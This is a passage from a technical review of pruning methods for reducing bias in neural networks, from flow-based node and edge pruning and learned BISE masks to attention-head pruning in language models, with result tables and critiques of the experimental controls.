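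Node pruning and edge pruning therefore differ both in which component is cut and in how the ranking uses weights. A cleaner experiment, which Venkatesh and colleagues do not report, would also rank nodes by a weighted score, such as the ratio times the total size of the outgoing weights.

### The trade-off curves

On the artificial data, pruning by the ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points on average and accuracy by about 2. The networks started with a bias of about 65% and an accuracy a little under 70%. Random guessing gives 50% for both, so pruning removed roughly two thirds of the excess bias and about a tenth of the excess accuracy.

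The size of the improvement depends on the unit. With two groups of equal size, the best guess of a person's group from a yes-or-no output is right with probability

b = ½ + g/2,

where g is the difference between the rates at which the groups receive "yes". If b falls from 65% to 55%, g falls from 30 to 10 percentage points. In bits, the information about the group falls from 0.066 to 0.007, a drop of nearly nine tenths. The accuracy lost is the same 2 points in each case, so a report in bits would make the same edit look more impressive.

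Pruning whole nodes did better than pruning edges on the census data, but had at most a slight advantage on the artificial data. In the larger network, Venkatesh and colleagues compare pruning two nodes with pruning six edges, which removes the same number of edges unless either node is in the last hidden layer. They suggest that reducing the influence of an entire derived feature is more robust than editing individual edges. That is plausible, since a neuron with one edge left can still pass on its signal. But the edge rule tends to select edges with large weights, so edge pruning could also have done worse because it cut edges that matter for accuracy.

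Pruning paths worked much like pruning edges when ranked by bias flow divided by accuracy flow. On the artificial data, cutting one, two or three paths gave similar results, probably because the highest-scoring paths share most of their edges. Cutting more nodes or edges mostly extended the trade-off curve towards lower bias and lower accuracy without changing its shape much, although cutting three nodes sometimes gave a better curve throughout. The digit network showed similar trends. Larger networks generally needed more cuts for a comparable trade-off.

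These are averages over 100 networks trained on the same data from different starting weights, and the error bars in the plots show one standard error of the mean. The standard deviation between individual networks is ten times as large, because the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √100. A strategy with a clearly better average curve may therefore still do worse on a particular network. Venkatesh and colleagues acknowledge that the suggested interventions vary widely in how well they perform. They chose the cuts and measured the results on the same half of the data, which could favour the flow-based rankings, though the effect is probably small with thousands of examples and so few components.

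### Reversed, random and negative-weight controls

Pruning a network indiscriminately can also lower its measured bias, so Venkatesh and colleagues first checked their ranking by reversing the ratio and pruning the components with the most accuracy flow relative to bias flow. On the artificial data, accuracy held steady for a while and then fell, while bias rose from about 65% to well over 70%. This rules out the idea that pruning reduces bias no matter which components are removed.

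They suggest that other edges, probably from more biased nodes, compensate for the ones removed. Their diagram of the flows in one network suggests a simple way this could happen. The strongest accuracy flows start from X₃, the only unbiased feature, and the strongest bias flows start from X₁ and X₂. Reversed pruning would weaken the influence of X₃ first and leave the output relying even more on features that work for only one group. Cutting the components with relatively the most accuracy flow did not immediately reduce accuracy, which counts slightly against the measure.

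On the census data, pruning by the reversed ranking reduced accuracy quickly and raised bias only modestly. Venkatesh and colleagues think that accuracy flows dominate in these networks, whereas bias flows dominate in the networks trained on artificial data. When they pruned paths in the larger census network by the reversed ranking, bias did not rise. They suggest that paths may therefore be more specific to one kind of information.

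Another possible explanation is that the edge and path scores include the weight in both the ranking and its reverse. In the invented example, B's heavy edge scores 1.5 whichever flow is in the numerator, so both rankings prune it first. The reversed ranking is therefore a true opposite for nodes, but not for edges or paths.

Beating a reversed ranking is also fairly weak evidence, because the reversed ranking could do unusually badly and the original could still be no better than chance. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore added a random control for both nodes and edges. The random curves fell between the other two, and pruning by the ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow gave a better trade-off than pruning at random. This is the best evidence in the study that measuring the flows helps to choose what to cut. They ran this control only on the small census network, with the fast Gaussian estimates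 of flow, so it does not show whether the same is true of the digit network, where flow barely predicted the effect of removing a single edge.

The last control tests whether multiplying outgoing weights by a negative number could reduce bias more than setting them to zero. Suppose two neurons each raise men's scores by 1. Removing one neuron leaves a difference of 1 between the sexes, but multiplying its outgoing weight by −1 makes the two cancel. Venkatesh and colleagues tried factors from −0.1 to −1 on the larger census network, again with the fast estimates. Bias rose again once the factor went below zero. A signal with its sign flipped still contains the same information, and in these networks flipping it evidently restored more of the dependence than it cancelled.

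None of these controls compares the ratio with a simpler rule. Ranking by bias flow alone would show whether accuracy flow helps to protect accuracy. A ranking by weight alone is also missing here. Both tests would have needed little compute in networks this small.

### How much accuracy the labels force a network to lose

The best possible trade-off between accuracy and bias also differs between the datasets. In the artificial data, the label is independent of the group, so a perfect predictor would have no bias. On the skewed census data, exact parity limits accuracy to 83%.

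Zhao and Gordon, whose theorem gives this limit, also prove a version for predictors that keep part of the dependence. The error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the difference between their true rates minus the remaining difference g between their predicted rates. The true rates differ by 1/3 in the census sample, and g = 2b − 1, so

accuracy ≤ b + 1/3.

At a bias of two thirds, the same as in the labels, the limit is 100%. Below two thirds, each percentage point of bias removed lowers the limit by one point.

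The same formula applies to the digits, which have the same skew. The digit network starts with about 98% accuracy and a bias of about 65%, so it is already at the limit set by the formula. Reducing its bias to 55% by any method must lower its accuracy to about 88% or less. Losing only 2 points of accuracy for a 10-point reduction in bias, as on the artificial data, is impossible here, so a steeper loss on the digits doesn't show that pruning works worse in deeper networks.

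The small census networks, by contrast, start at roughly 70% to 80% accuracy. This is below the 83% maximum under parity, so the theorem alone doesn't imply that they must lose accuracy. A loss is still likely, because sex alone predicts the skewed labels with 67% accuracy, and a network that gets some of its accuracy from proxies for sex, such as working hours, will lose that part if an edit removes the dependence. To recover the loss, the network would have to make better use of the other information in its features, and pruning doesn't train it to do that.

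In the artificial data, the features rather than the labels may limit how well a network can combine accuracy and parity. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) traces the trade-off to cases in which the available features separate the labels less well for one group than for the other, and proves that there are ideal data distributions on which fairness and accuracy do not conflict. The artificial data closely match this case, since group 0 has only the weak feature X₃. A network that stopped using X₁ and X₂ would treat the groups alike but predict badly for everyone. Better features for group 0 could improve both accuracy and parity, which pruning cannot do.

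### Comparison with other ways of reducing bias

Venkatesh and colleagues call their work an initial exploration and say they have not tested the approach rigorously enough for use in real systems. They do not claim that their trade-offs are optimal, and they expect methods that include bias in the training objective to do much better.

Zhao and Gordon tested such a method on the census data, without the artificial skew, using a network with hidden layers of 500, 200 and 100 neurons. They trained a second network to predict each person's sex from the first network's last hidden layer, and rewarded the first network for making this difficult. At one reward strength, the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income fell from 18.9 to 3.2 percentage points, while the overall error rose only from 15.7% to 16.6%. A reward ten times as strong reduced the gap only a little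 further, to 2.8 points, and raised the error to 20.1%. These results can't be compared directly with those from pruning because the networks and data differ too much.

A good trade-off does not necessarily require intervening during training. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) compares more than 11,000 models on 11 tasks. In every case, adjusting the outputs of the most accurate model after training could match the best available trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates. On the census data, *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) reports that decision rules computed from a simple model's estimated probabilities clearly beat an earlier training-time method. Flow-based pruning may therefore be weak more because its edits are crude than because they are made after training.

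Zhao and Gordon object that one well-known method of adjusting outputs requires knowing each person's group at prediction time, which is often impossible. Adjusting outputs also leaves the inside of the network unchanged, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know which connections to change, for example in a brain.

*CutClean* combines training with pruning in much larger image networks. It attaches a small classifier to each block of layers to detect a private attribute, and trains the network to minimize the information in these classifiers' guesses. It then removes whole channels, which are the outputs of individual image filters. Leakage of the attribute helps determine how many channels can be removed, but the method chooses those with the smallest weights, regardless of what information they carry.

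On photographs of faces labelled by hair colour, the full procedure removed 60% of the channels. The private classifier on the last block was 63% accurate, compared with 88% in an ordinary network, while accuracy on hair colour fell from 92% to 90%. But the training penalty had already reduced the private classifier's accuracy to about 51% on validation data before any pruning, so the gain in privacy seems to come from the training, and the pruning seems mainly to make the network smaller. Showing that the pruning does more would require comparing its choice of channels with a random choice in the same trained network.

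## Learning which units to remove from image and text classifiers

De Moura Matos and colleagues compare their choice of units with a random one. Their method, Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction (BISE), removes whole neurons and image filters and leaves the remaining weights as ordinary training left them, so any improvement has to come from the choice of units. Venkatesh and colleagues chose what to remove by measuring flows and ranking the components once. BISE instead gives each unit an on-off switch and trains all the switches together. The full set of switches is called a mask.

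The method assumes that a biased network already contains an unbiased subnetwork, a subset of its units or weights that can do the task without relying on the unwanted attribute. In *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) reported that such subnetworks exist even in models that rely on a misleading cue. Researchers were already using learned masks to find the parts of a network that perform particular functions. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) credits Csordás and colleagues with doing this in 2021 by training on-off masks over weights.

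*Debiasing surgeon* (Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues, 2024) had already used masks to remove bias, but trained them on balanced data, in which the attribute and the label are unrelated. BISE instead trains its mask on the same skewed data as the original network.

### Bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples

The main test uses BiasedMNIST, a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds in which each digit has its own usual colour. A training image is bias-aligned if its colour matches its digit and bias-conflicting if it does not. When 99% of the 60,000 training images are aligned, only 600 conflict, and a network can be right 99% of the time using only the colour.

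In the test images, colour and digit are unrelated, so a network that uses only colour scores 10%. Accuracy on this balanced test depends on both how well the network recognises digits and how much it relies on colour. This makes methods easy to compare, but either factor could cause a low score.

A mask trained on the skewed images in the ordinary way could simply keep the units that detect colour. BISE therefore gives the conflicting examples more influence on the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. If ρ is the aligned share and C is the number of classes, the weights are

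aligned: 1 / (Cρ)

conflicting: (C − 1) / (C(1 − ρ)).

With ten digits and 99% aligned images, each aligned image has a weight of about 0.1 and each conflicting image a weight of 90. The conflicting 1% then accounts for 90% of the total weight, the same share as in balanced data. *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (2022), which also trains masks over frozen network weights, argues theoretically that this kind of balancing is important for finding the best unbiased subnetwork.

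### How to train an on-off switch

Each unit i has one trainable number mᵢ. If hᵢ is the unit's output, BISE replaces it with

ĥᵢ = hᵢ · 1{σ(mᵢ/τ) ≥ 0.5},

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, σ is the S-shaped function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and τ is a positive number called the temperature. Since σ(t) reaches 0.5 at t = 0, the formula keeps a unit when mᵢ is zero or more and removes it when mᵢ is negative. Every mᵢ starts at zero, so the search starts from the intact network.

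Gradient descent can't train such a switch directly. A small change in mᵢ usually leaves the switch where it was, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction. BISE uses a standard trick, the straight-through estimator. The forward pass uses the real on-off switch, while the backward pass treats the switch as if it passed σ(mᵢ/τ) on unchanged. The gradient for mᵢ is then

(∂J/∂ĥᵢ) · hᵢ · s(1 − s)/τ, with s = σ(mᵢ/τ),

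where J is the loss. The first two factors together estimate how the loss would change if the unit's signal became stronger, which makes them a kind of attribution score. BISE therefore selects units by their estimated effect on the loss. It also keeps updating the estimates as other units switch off, whereas a single ranking of the intact network cannot take account of what has already gone. A unit that is off still gets a gradient, so it can come back.

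The temperature affects how easily units switch on or off, while the sign of mᵢ alone determines which are on at a given moment. For a unit with mᵢ = 0.1, the factor s(1 − s)/τ is about 0.25 at a temperature of 1 but only 0.005 at a temperature of 0.01. As the temperature falls, units with mᵢ well away from zero settle and only those with mᵢ near zero keep changing. De Moura Matos and colleagues halve the temperature every ten passes through the data until it drops below 0.001, which takes 100 passes.

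The search trains few switches, only 240 for a digit network with 531,210 weights. But it takes 100 passes, more than the 80 used to train the original network on the data with 99% aligned images. The search can be much shorter, since De Moura Matos and colleagues got almost the same accuracy when they halved the temperature after every pass.

### Estimating how much of the attribute remains

The loss has a second term, which penalizes information about the attribute. BISE attaches an auxiliary classifier to the signal that enters the network's last layer and trains it to guess the attribute from that signal. If Z is the attribute and Ẑ is the guess, the full loss is

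J = reweighted error on the label + γ · I(Ẑ; Z),

where I is mutual information and γ sets the strength of the penalty, normally 1. The switches change to reduce J, while the auxiliary classifier keeps training to guess the attribute as well as it can.

The penalty is meant to limit how much the network's own answer Ŷ can reveal about the attribute. It does so if I(Ẑ; Z) is at least as large as I(Ŷ; Z). The difference between them is

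I(Ẑ; Z) − I(Ŷ; Z) = H(Z | Ŷ) − H(Z | Ẑ).

If the auxiliary classifier is always right, its guess leaves no uncertainty about the attribute. The last term is then zero and the difference can't be negative, so the estimate is an upper bound. More generally, the bound holds whenever the guess leaves no more uncertainty about the attribute than the network's answer does.

A perfect guess is most realistic before the edit, when the colour is easy to read from the signal. As the edit succeeds, the auxiliary classifier gets worse, and a low estimate may mean only that the auxiliary classifier has missed something the task classifier still uses. De Moura Matos and colleagues therefore retrain it repeatedly, but they acknowledge that they cannot always ensure a perfect guess.

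The skewed data cause another difficulty because digit and colour nearly always match in training, so even a signal that contained only the digit's shape would seem to reveal the colour. To avoid penalizing such signals, De Moura Matos and colleagues propose computing the information only over conflicting examples, where digit and colour don't match. But the auxiliary classifier still trains on all the images, so it may learn to guess the colour from the shape, and on conflicting examples that guess is always wrong. The estimate would then be low, no more than about 0.15 bits, even if the signal still contained plenty of information about colour.

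### Results on digits, faces and comments

The table shows accuracy on the balanced digits. Fine-tuning means that De Moura Matos and colleagues then trained the pruned network's weights with the reweighted error. The last column gives results for a contrastive method that trains the whole network with losses designed to counter bias. It did best, or tied for best, at every level.

| Aligned training images | Unedited | BISE | BISE, then fine-tuning | Full training against bias |
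|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 75.1% | 92.2% | 96.3% | 97.7% |
| 99.7% | 66.1% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| 99.9% | 10.0% | 15.7% | 60.5% | 94.0% |

At the first three levels, removing units eliminates about two thirds to three quarters of the errors and makes the network 21% to 35% smaller. These are averages over only three runs, but the gains are much larger than the variation between runs.

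On CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair and the unwanted attribute is perceived sex. BISE raised accuracy on balanced test images from 76.5% to 89.7% while removing about two thirds of the parameters. The best competing method, again the contrastive one, reached 91.4%.

CivilComments is a collection of comments from online forums, which a language model called BERT classifies as toxic or not. The unwanted attribute is whether a comment mentions any of eight categories such as "female", "black" or "Muslim". The comments therefore fall into four groups, toxic or non-toxic, with or without such a mention. De Moura Matos and colleagues report that the lowest accuracy among the four groups rose from 59.6% before the edit to 80.4% after it, equal to the result of the best competing method.

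Much of this last gain depends on a validation set, which De Moura Matos and colleagues describe as unbiased. BISE produces a series of masks during training, and when a validation set is available, they choose the mask that does best on it. Without that choice, the final mask reaches only 67.9%, so the validation data account for 12.5 of the 20.8 points gained. The final mask also removes 46% of neurons instead of 26%, so the search seems to have gone on too long. The choice matters much less on digits and faces, and on faces the final mask is slightly better than the chosen one. BISE therefore needs no balanced data to train the mask, but on this text task it needed some to choose the stopping point.

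The method also needs the attribute of each training example, or a good guess at it. Colour is easy to learn, so a second network trained for one pass classifies images mostly by colour. When De Moura Matos and colleagues used this network's predictions in place of the true colour labels, accuracy on the digits fell by less than half a point. On the faces, accuracy fell by about 2 points to 87.5%, although that figure comes from the three best runs.

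### Corrupted photographs and two simultaneous biases

Corrupted-CIFAR10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and each kind usually has its own distortion, such as fog or motion blur. BISE raised accuracy from 47.2% to 55.4% when 95% of examples were aligned, and from 33.4% to 42.8% when 98% were. At 99%, accuracy fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, and at 99.5% it stayed at about 22%. The standard deviation between runs at 99% was over 11 points, so some masks must have done much more damage than others.

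Those networks probably did contain good subnetworks. Nahon and colleagues trained masks on balanced images for networks of the same design with similar starting accuracy, and reached about 58% at the 99% level and 52% at 99.5%. Their masks over individual weights removed only 3% and 7% of the weights at these levels, while BISE removed 92% and 78% of the parameters. Training on balanced images may also have added new information, since choosing among millions of weights is a form of training. But they got almost the same accuracy by switching whole units on and off, which leaves much less room for new learning. BISE seems to have failed here because it could not identify the right units from the skewed data.

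Multi-Color MNIST, a dataset with two misleading colours, was also difficult. The colour of the left half of the background matches the digit in 99% of training images, and the colour of the right half matches in 95%. The table gives the accuracy for each combination.

| Left colour / right colour | Unedited | BISE | BISE, then fine-tuning | Mask trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches / matches | 100% | 100% | 100% | 34.6% |
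| Matches / conflicts | 97.2% | 88.8% | 97.5% | 35.2% |
| Conflicts / matches | 30.3% | 44.5% | 71.1% | 39.9% |
| Conflicts / conflicts | 5.2% | 7.7% | 13.7% | 35.9% |
| Average | 58.2% | 60.3% | 70.6% | 36.4% |

The unedited network relies mainly on the left colour. BISE weakens this dependence somewhat, but accuracy also falls when only the right colour conflicts, so part of the dependence seems to have moved to the right colour. When both colours conflict, the network is still wrong more than 90% of the time. Both colours conflict in only about one training image in 2,000.

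De Moura Matos and colleagues point out that BISE has a clearly higher average accuracy than the mask Nahon and colleagues trained on balanced data. However, BISE is clearly worse on the worst group. The mask gives nearly the same accuracy in all four groups, so its network no longer depends much on either colour, but it has become bad at reading digits. Neither subnetwork would be much use in practice.

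### Reweighting the examples or removing the information

De Moura Matos and colleagues trained masks with and without each part of the loss to find out which part matters. They used a digit dataset in which 99% of the images are aligned. The unedited network is 88.9% accurate.

| Reweighted examples | Information penalty | Accuracy | Parameters removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 91.9% | 5.8% |
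| Yes | No | 96.0% | 18.5% |
| No | Yes | 91.1% | 18.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 96.1% | 20.9% |

Reweighting the examples raises accuracy by 4.1 points. Adding the information penalty to the reweighted loss raises it by a further 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs. Without reweighting, the penalty roughly triples the number of parameters removed but does not make the network more accurate. De Moura Matos and colleagues suggest that the extra pruning removes features related to the bias. It could equally remove features of any kind, because in this test they did not measure how easily a classifier could read the colour with and without the penalty.

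Even the mask trained with neither part gains 3 points. It was trained on the same skewed images and with the same kind of loss as the original network, so it is not obvious why removing units helps. Part of the gain may come from choosing the best mask on unbiased validation data.

Other results also suggest that the balance of the examples is what matters. When De Moura Matos and colleagues ran Nahon and colleagues' method on the skewed digits instead of balanced ones, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 80.6%. That method has an information penalty too, but no reweighting. On balanced digits it works well, and there Nahon and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty:

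| Penalty strength γ | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy of a colour classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.2% | 21.5% |
| 10 | 97.8% | 15.7% |
| 50 | 93.7% | 16.0% |
| 200 | 23.3% | 10.6% |

The weakest penalty gives the best accuracy. The strongest reduces the colour classifier's accuracy almost to chance (10%), but it also removes most of the network's ability to recognise digits.

BISE leaves much more colour information in the network than the method from Nahon and colleagues. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained a fresh colour classifier on balanced images, so that it could not guess the colour from the digit. It was 97.6% accurate on the signal inside the unedited network and still 82.1% accurate after BISE. Yet the pruned network classifies digits almost as accurately as the one from Nahon and colleagues, at 96.1% against 97.8%. The two studies trained their colour classifiers differently,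 so the colour figures are not exactly comparable, but a difference this large means that the amount of colour information in the signal is a poor measure of how much the last layer uses it.

The effect of units on the error in conflicting examples was a much better guide here for choosing among them than the information they carry. This evidence against measured flow is weaker than it may seem, because the component test covers only one dataset and the penalty depends on an auxiliary classifier that may miss the colour. The penalty also applies to the whole signal entering the last layer, whereas a flow applies to each unit separately. The penalty may matter more when the aim is privacy, since the balanced test doesn't measure how well the attribute is hidden.

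### Random pruning, magnitude pruning and fine-tuning

De Moura Matos and colleagues used the same digit data to compare their method with two simpler ways of choosing filters. With random pruning, accuracy fell quickly as more filters were removed. With magnitude pruning, which removes the filters with the smallest weights first, accuracy fell more slowly but never rose above that of the unedited network. When they removed filters in the order of their trained numbers mᵢ, accuracy rose above the unedited level, peaked near the number of filters that BISE would remove, and then fell.

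This shows that the benefit of pruning depends on which filters one removes. The comparison is still a little one-sided, because neither of the other methods uses the colour labels. A stricter test would include another ranking based on the same reweighted examples, for instance by removing each filter in turn and measuring the error on conflicting images. This would take little compute for a network with 240 filters.

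Fine-tuning adds 2 points on the digits at the 99% level and 5 points at 99.7%. The gains are larger where pruning failed: 19 points on the corrupted photographs with 99% aligned examples, and 45 points on the digits with 99.9%. De Moura Matos and colleagues do not report the same fine-tuning for the unpruned network, so it is unclear whether pruning makes fine-tuning more effective or only makes the network smaller.

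Some of the damage that fine-tuning repairs may come from outdated values in the normalization layers. In the digit network, these layers rescale signals using stored averages and spreads, which are out of date once many filters are removed. Updating only these stored values during the search raised accuracy from 96.1% to 97.3% at the 99% level and from 90.8% to 94.0% at 99.7%. A pruned network's accuracy can therefore understate how good the choice of units was.

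### When the attribute almost determines the label

If every cow in the training photographs stood on grass and nothing else did, no method could tell from those photographs which of the two it should detect. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, turned this into a general limit. Let X be the signal inside the network after a method has removed information about the attribute Z, and let Y be the true label. Then

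I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z) + H(Y | Z).

The reason is that information about the label can be of two sorts. Some of it overlaps with the attribute, and the signal can't contain more of this than it contains about the attribute, I(X; Z). The rest concerns what is still uncertain about the label once the attribute is known, and there are only H(Y | Z) bits of that. In symbols, by the chain rule,

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z) ≤ I(X; Z) + H(Y | Z).

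If the attribute determines the label, H(Y | Z) is zero. A signal with no information about the attribute then has none about the label either, so a classifier using it can do no better than guessing.

Li and colleagues tested existing methods that act during training rather than by pruning. They used coloured digits, where each digit has its own colour with some random variation, and less variation means a stronger bias. Earlier studies had used variances from 0.02 to 0.05. Li and colleagues extended the range down to zero and trained 15 networks at each level. As the variance fell, every method eventually became no better than ordinary training, at variances between 0.002 and 0.012. Methods that had looked equally good in the usual range failed at quite different variances.

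They then removed all the conflicting examples from two real datasets. On CelebA, ordinary training gave 66% accuracy on balanced faces, and six methods for removing bias gave between 63% and 67%. On the census data, ordinary training and all six methods gave 50% to 51%, no better than guessing. The signal inside each network still contained nearly the full bit of information about sex.

BISE appears to break the limit. With ten equally common digits, the label has 3.32 bits of entropy. When 99% of the images are aligned, H(Y | Z) is about 0.11 bits, so a signal with no information about colour could reveal at most that much about the digit. Yet BISE's subnetwork classifies 96.1% of the balanced digits correctly, and masks that remove nearly all the colour do slightly better.

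The bound applies to one set of data at a time. In the balanced test images, colour is unrelated to the digit, so H(Y | Z) is the full 3.32 bits and the bound allows perfect accuracy. A signal that contains only the digit's shape has no information about colour in those images, but it has about 3.2 bits in the skewed ones, where shape predicts colour. The bound is therefore severe for a method that requires the signal to be independent of colour in the skewed data. BISE largely avoids this by reweighting the examples to imitate balanced data, which works as long as there are some conflicting examples to reweight.

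The next table compares H(Y | Z) with the change in accuracy that BISE produces without fine-tuning. The entropies are calculated assuming that the conflicting examples are spread evenly over the other nine colours or distortions.

| Aligned examples | H(Y \| Z) in bits | Change on digits | Change on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.44 | | +8.2 points |
| 98% | 0.20 | | +9.4 points |
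| 99% | 0.11 | +7.2 points | −3.8 points |
| 99.5% | 0.06 | +17.1 points | −0.1 points |
| 99.7% | 0.04 | +24.7 points | |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | +5.7 points | |

The strength of the bias alone doesn't predict whether BISE will work. At bias levels of 99% and 99.5%, it helps with the digits but not with the photographs, although H(Y | Z) is the same for both. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that the benefit should shrink towards zero as the bias gets stronger, and BISE does eventually fail on both datasets. On the digits, however, its benefit first grows, because the unedited network gets worse faster than the subnetwork does.

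The bound also does not explain the collapse on the digits when 99.9% of the images are aligned. Full training against bias reached 94.0% at that level, so the few conflicting images, about 60 in 60,000, contain enough information to learn the digits. The unedited network scored exactly what colour alone would give. It had probably never learned to recognise the shapes, so there was no unbiased subnetwork to find, and even Nahon and colleagues' masks reached only about 20% with balanced data. Pruning can uncover a feature only after the network has learned it. When Nahon and colleagues extracted subnetworks at different stages of training, with 99% of the images aligned, the best subnetwork was 13% accurate after one pass through the data, 46% after ten passes, and 98% at the end of training.

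*SABAF* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of their study, proves that a method can remove an attribute completely and still predict as well as possible only if there are data in which the attribute does not fully determine the label. When the training set has no conflicting examples, these data must come from elsewhere, but they need not include labels for the task. Li and colleagues used an additional collection of faces, labelled for sex but not hair colour, to train a filter that removes information about sex from photographs. They then trained a hair-colour classifier on the filtered images. Accuracy rose from 66% to 72% on the balanced faces and from 34% to 47% on the conflicting ones. On the census data, the same approach raised balanced accuracy from 51% to 75%. Without the additional data, the filter made practically no difference on either dataset.

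## Attention heads: removing the whole head or only part of its output

BISE removes whole neurons and image filters, along with any useful work they do. In language models, a common target is the attention head, which may also serve several purposes. Some methods remove whole heads and focus on choosing the right ones. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) compares removing a whole head with removing only a few directions from its output, while keeping the choice of heads almost fixed.

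A language model of the common transformer type divides a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. An attention head moves information between these lists. For each token it computes three shorter lists, a query, a key and a value. It then measures how well one token's query matches the keys of other tokens, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

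output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V.

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. In "The nurse said she was late", a head at the position of "she" might give most of the weight to "nurse", which brings information about the nurse to that position. Each layer joins the outputs of its heads into one list and multiplies it by a matrix. Removing a head means setting its part of the list to zero before the multiplication.

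### Scoring each head alone

Zayed, Mordido and colleagues developed a pruning method called FASP in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers* (2023). To measure bias, they prompt a model with sentences that mention different groups, and a classifier rates the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. They then add up how far each group's toxicity rating is from the average. If two groups get ratings of 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.7 and the bias is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

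The measure of general ability is perplexity, the exponential of the average of −ln p over an ordinary text, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always split its probability evenly over 20 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 20.

FASP removes each head h alone and records two differences:

z_bias(h) = bias with h − bias without h

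z_ppl(h) = perplexity with h − perplexity without h.

The method protects the heads whose removal raises perplexity most, which make up 30% of all heads in five of the six models. It then prunes the remaining heads whose removal lowers bias most. Gender bias fell by 8% in Llama 2, the largest model, and by 19% to 39.5% in the others.

Zayed and colleagues also ranked heads by the difference in bias alone and by the difference in perplexity alone. Ranking by bias usually reduced bias further, but often raised perplexity beyond acceptable levels. Ranking by perplexity preserved the model's ability but did not reduce bias consistently. Using both therefore helps, but the experiments with bias flow and accuracy flow did not test this.

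Zayed and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of removing single heads do not simply add up. If two heads do the same useful job, for example, FASP might protect neither and prune both.

### Searching over sets of heads

Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, search over sets of heads instead. The version of Llama 2 that they use has 1,024 heads and therefore 2^1024 possible sets, so they use simulated annealing, a randomized search. It starts from a random set and repeatedly adds or drops one head, aiming to lower

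cost = ε · bias + (1 − ε) · perplexity,

where both quantities are rescaled and ε sets their relative importance. The search accepts any change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost by ΔE, the search still accepts it with probability e^(−ΔE/T). An increase of 0.1 therefore has a 37% chance when the temperature T is 0.1, but less than a 1% chance when T is 0.02. T starts high and falls gradually, so the search can escape from poor solutions early on and settles down later.

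Measuring bias and perplexity once on Llama 2 takes about 13 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). Dasu and colleagues therefore trained two small networks to predict both from which heads are removed, using measurements from about 27,000 random sets of heads. A prediction takes a third of a millisecond, so a three-hour search can examine about 30 million sets. Collecting the measurements and training the networks took about 1,900 GPU hours. At 13 minutes per head, scoring the heads with FASP would take about 220 GPU hours.

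The table gives gender bias followed by perplexity, both from the experiments of Dasu and colleagues.

| Model | Unedited | Random heads | FASP | Attention Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.428 / 65.3 | 0.333 / 100.7 | 0.310 / 78.2 | 0.288 / 74.9 |
| GPT-2 | 0.402 / 43.6 | 0.292 / 56.3 | 0.270 / 58.1 | 0.255 / 52.1 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.399 / 35.6 | 0.168 / 54 million | 0.221 / 47.2 | 0.241 / 41.9 |
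| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.435 / 17.4 | 0.406 / 17.4 | 0.339 / 19.4 | 0.285 / 18.5 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.446 / 11.7 | 0.379 / 14.6 | 0.288 / 13.2 | 0.264 / 13.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.400 / 6.8 | 0.377 / 9.5 | 0.342 / 6.8 | 0.316 / 7.2 |

Attention Pruning does better than FASP on both measures in four of the six models. On GPT-Neo 125M, random pruning gives the lowest bias, but the pruned model has a perplexity of 54 million and can only produce gibberish. Dasu and colleagues point out that meaningless text has low bias by default.

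On GPT-2, random pruning achieves most of FASP's reduction in bias with slightly lower perplexity. Dasu and colleagues report their best result from random pruning, so this control is stronger than a typical random draw. Even so, scoring all 144 heads seems to have helped little on GPT-2. On GPT-J and Llama 2, both methods clearly do better than random pruning.

The bias measure can also mislead when the text is fluent, because halving the toxicity for every group would halve the differences between groups. Dasu and colleagues found that pruning for gender bias also lowered bias by race, nationality, sexual orientation and age in all six models. The same heads may contribute to all these biases, or the pruned models may be less toxic in general. *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related measure to evaluate a method that edits weights instead of removing heads.

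### Ranking heads by their gradients

Jahan's method, called ROBIN, uses sentences from WinoBias, a benchmark in which a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations. Zayed and colleagues give the example "The doctor told the nurse she will perform the surgery in two days". A model that takes "she" to mean the nurse has relied on a stereotype. Jahan does not ask the model whom the pronoun refers to. Instead, ROBIN swaps the gendered pronouns in each sentence, which gives 1,584 pairs, and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the pronouns in the two versions:

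gap = 100 × average of |p(first version) − p(second version)|.

If "he" has a probability of 0.6 and "she" has 0.3, the pair contributes 30 to the average.

To rank the heads, ROBIN calculates how sensitive the model's error on the pronoun is to small changes in a head's attention weights. The length of this gradient is the head's attribution score g for one sentence. Averaging g over all sentences gives G, and averaging g² gives C, which puts more weight on a few strong responses. ROBIN rescales both to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and adds them:

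F = z(G) + z(C).

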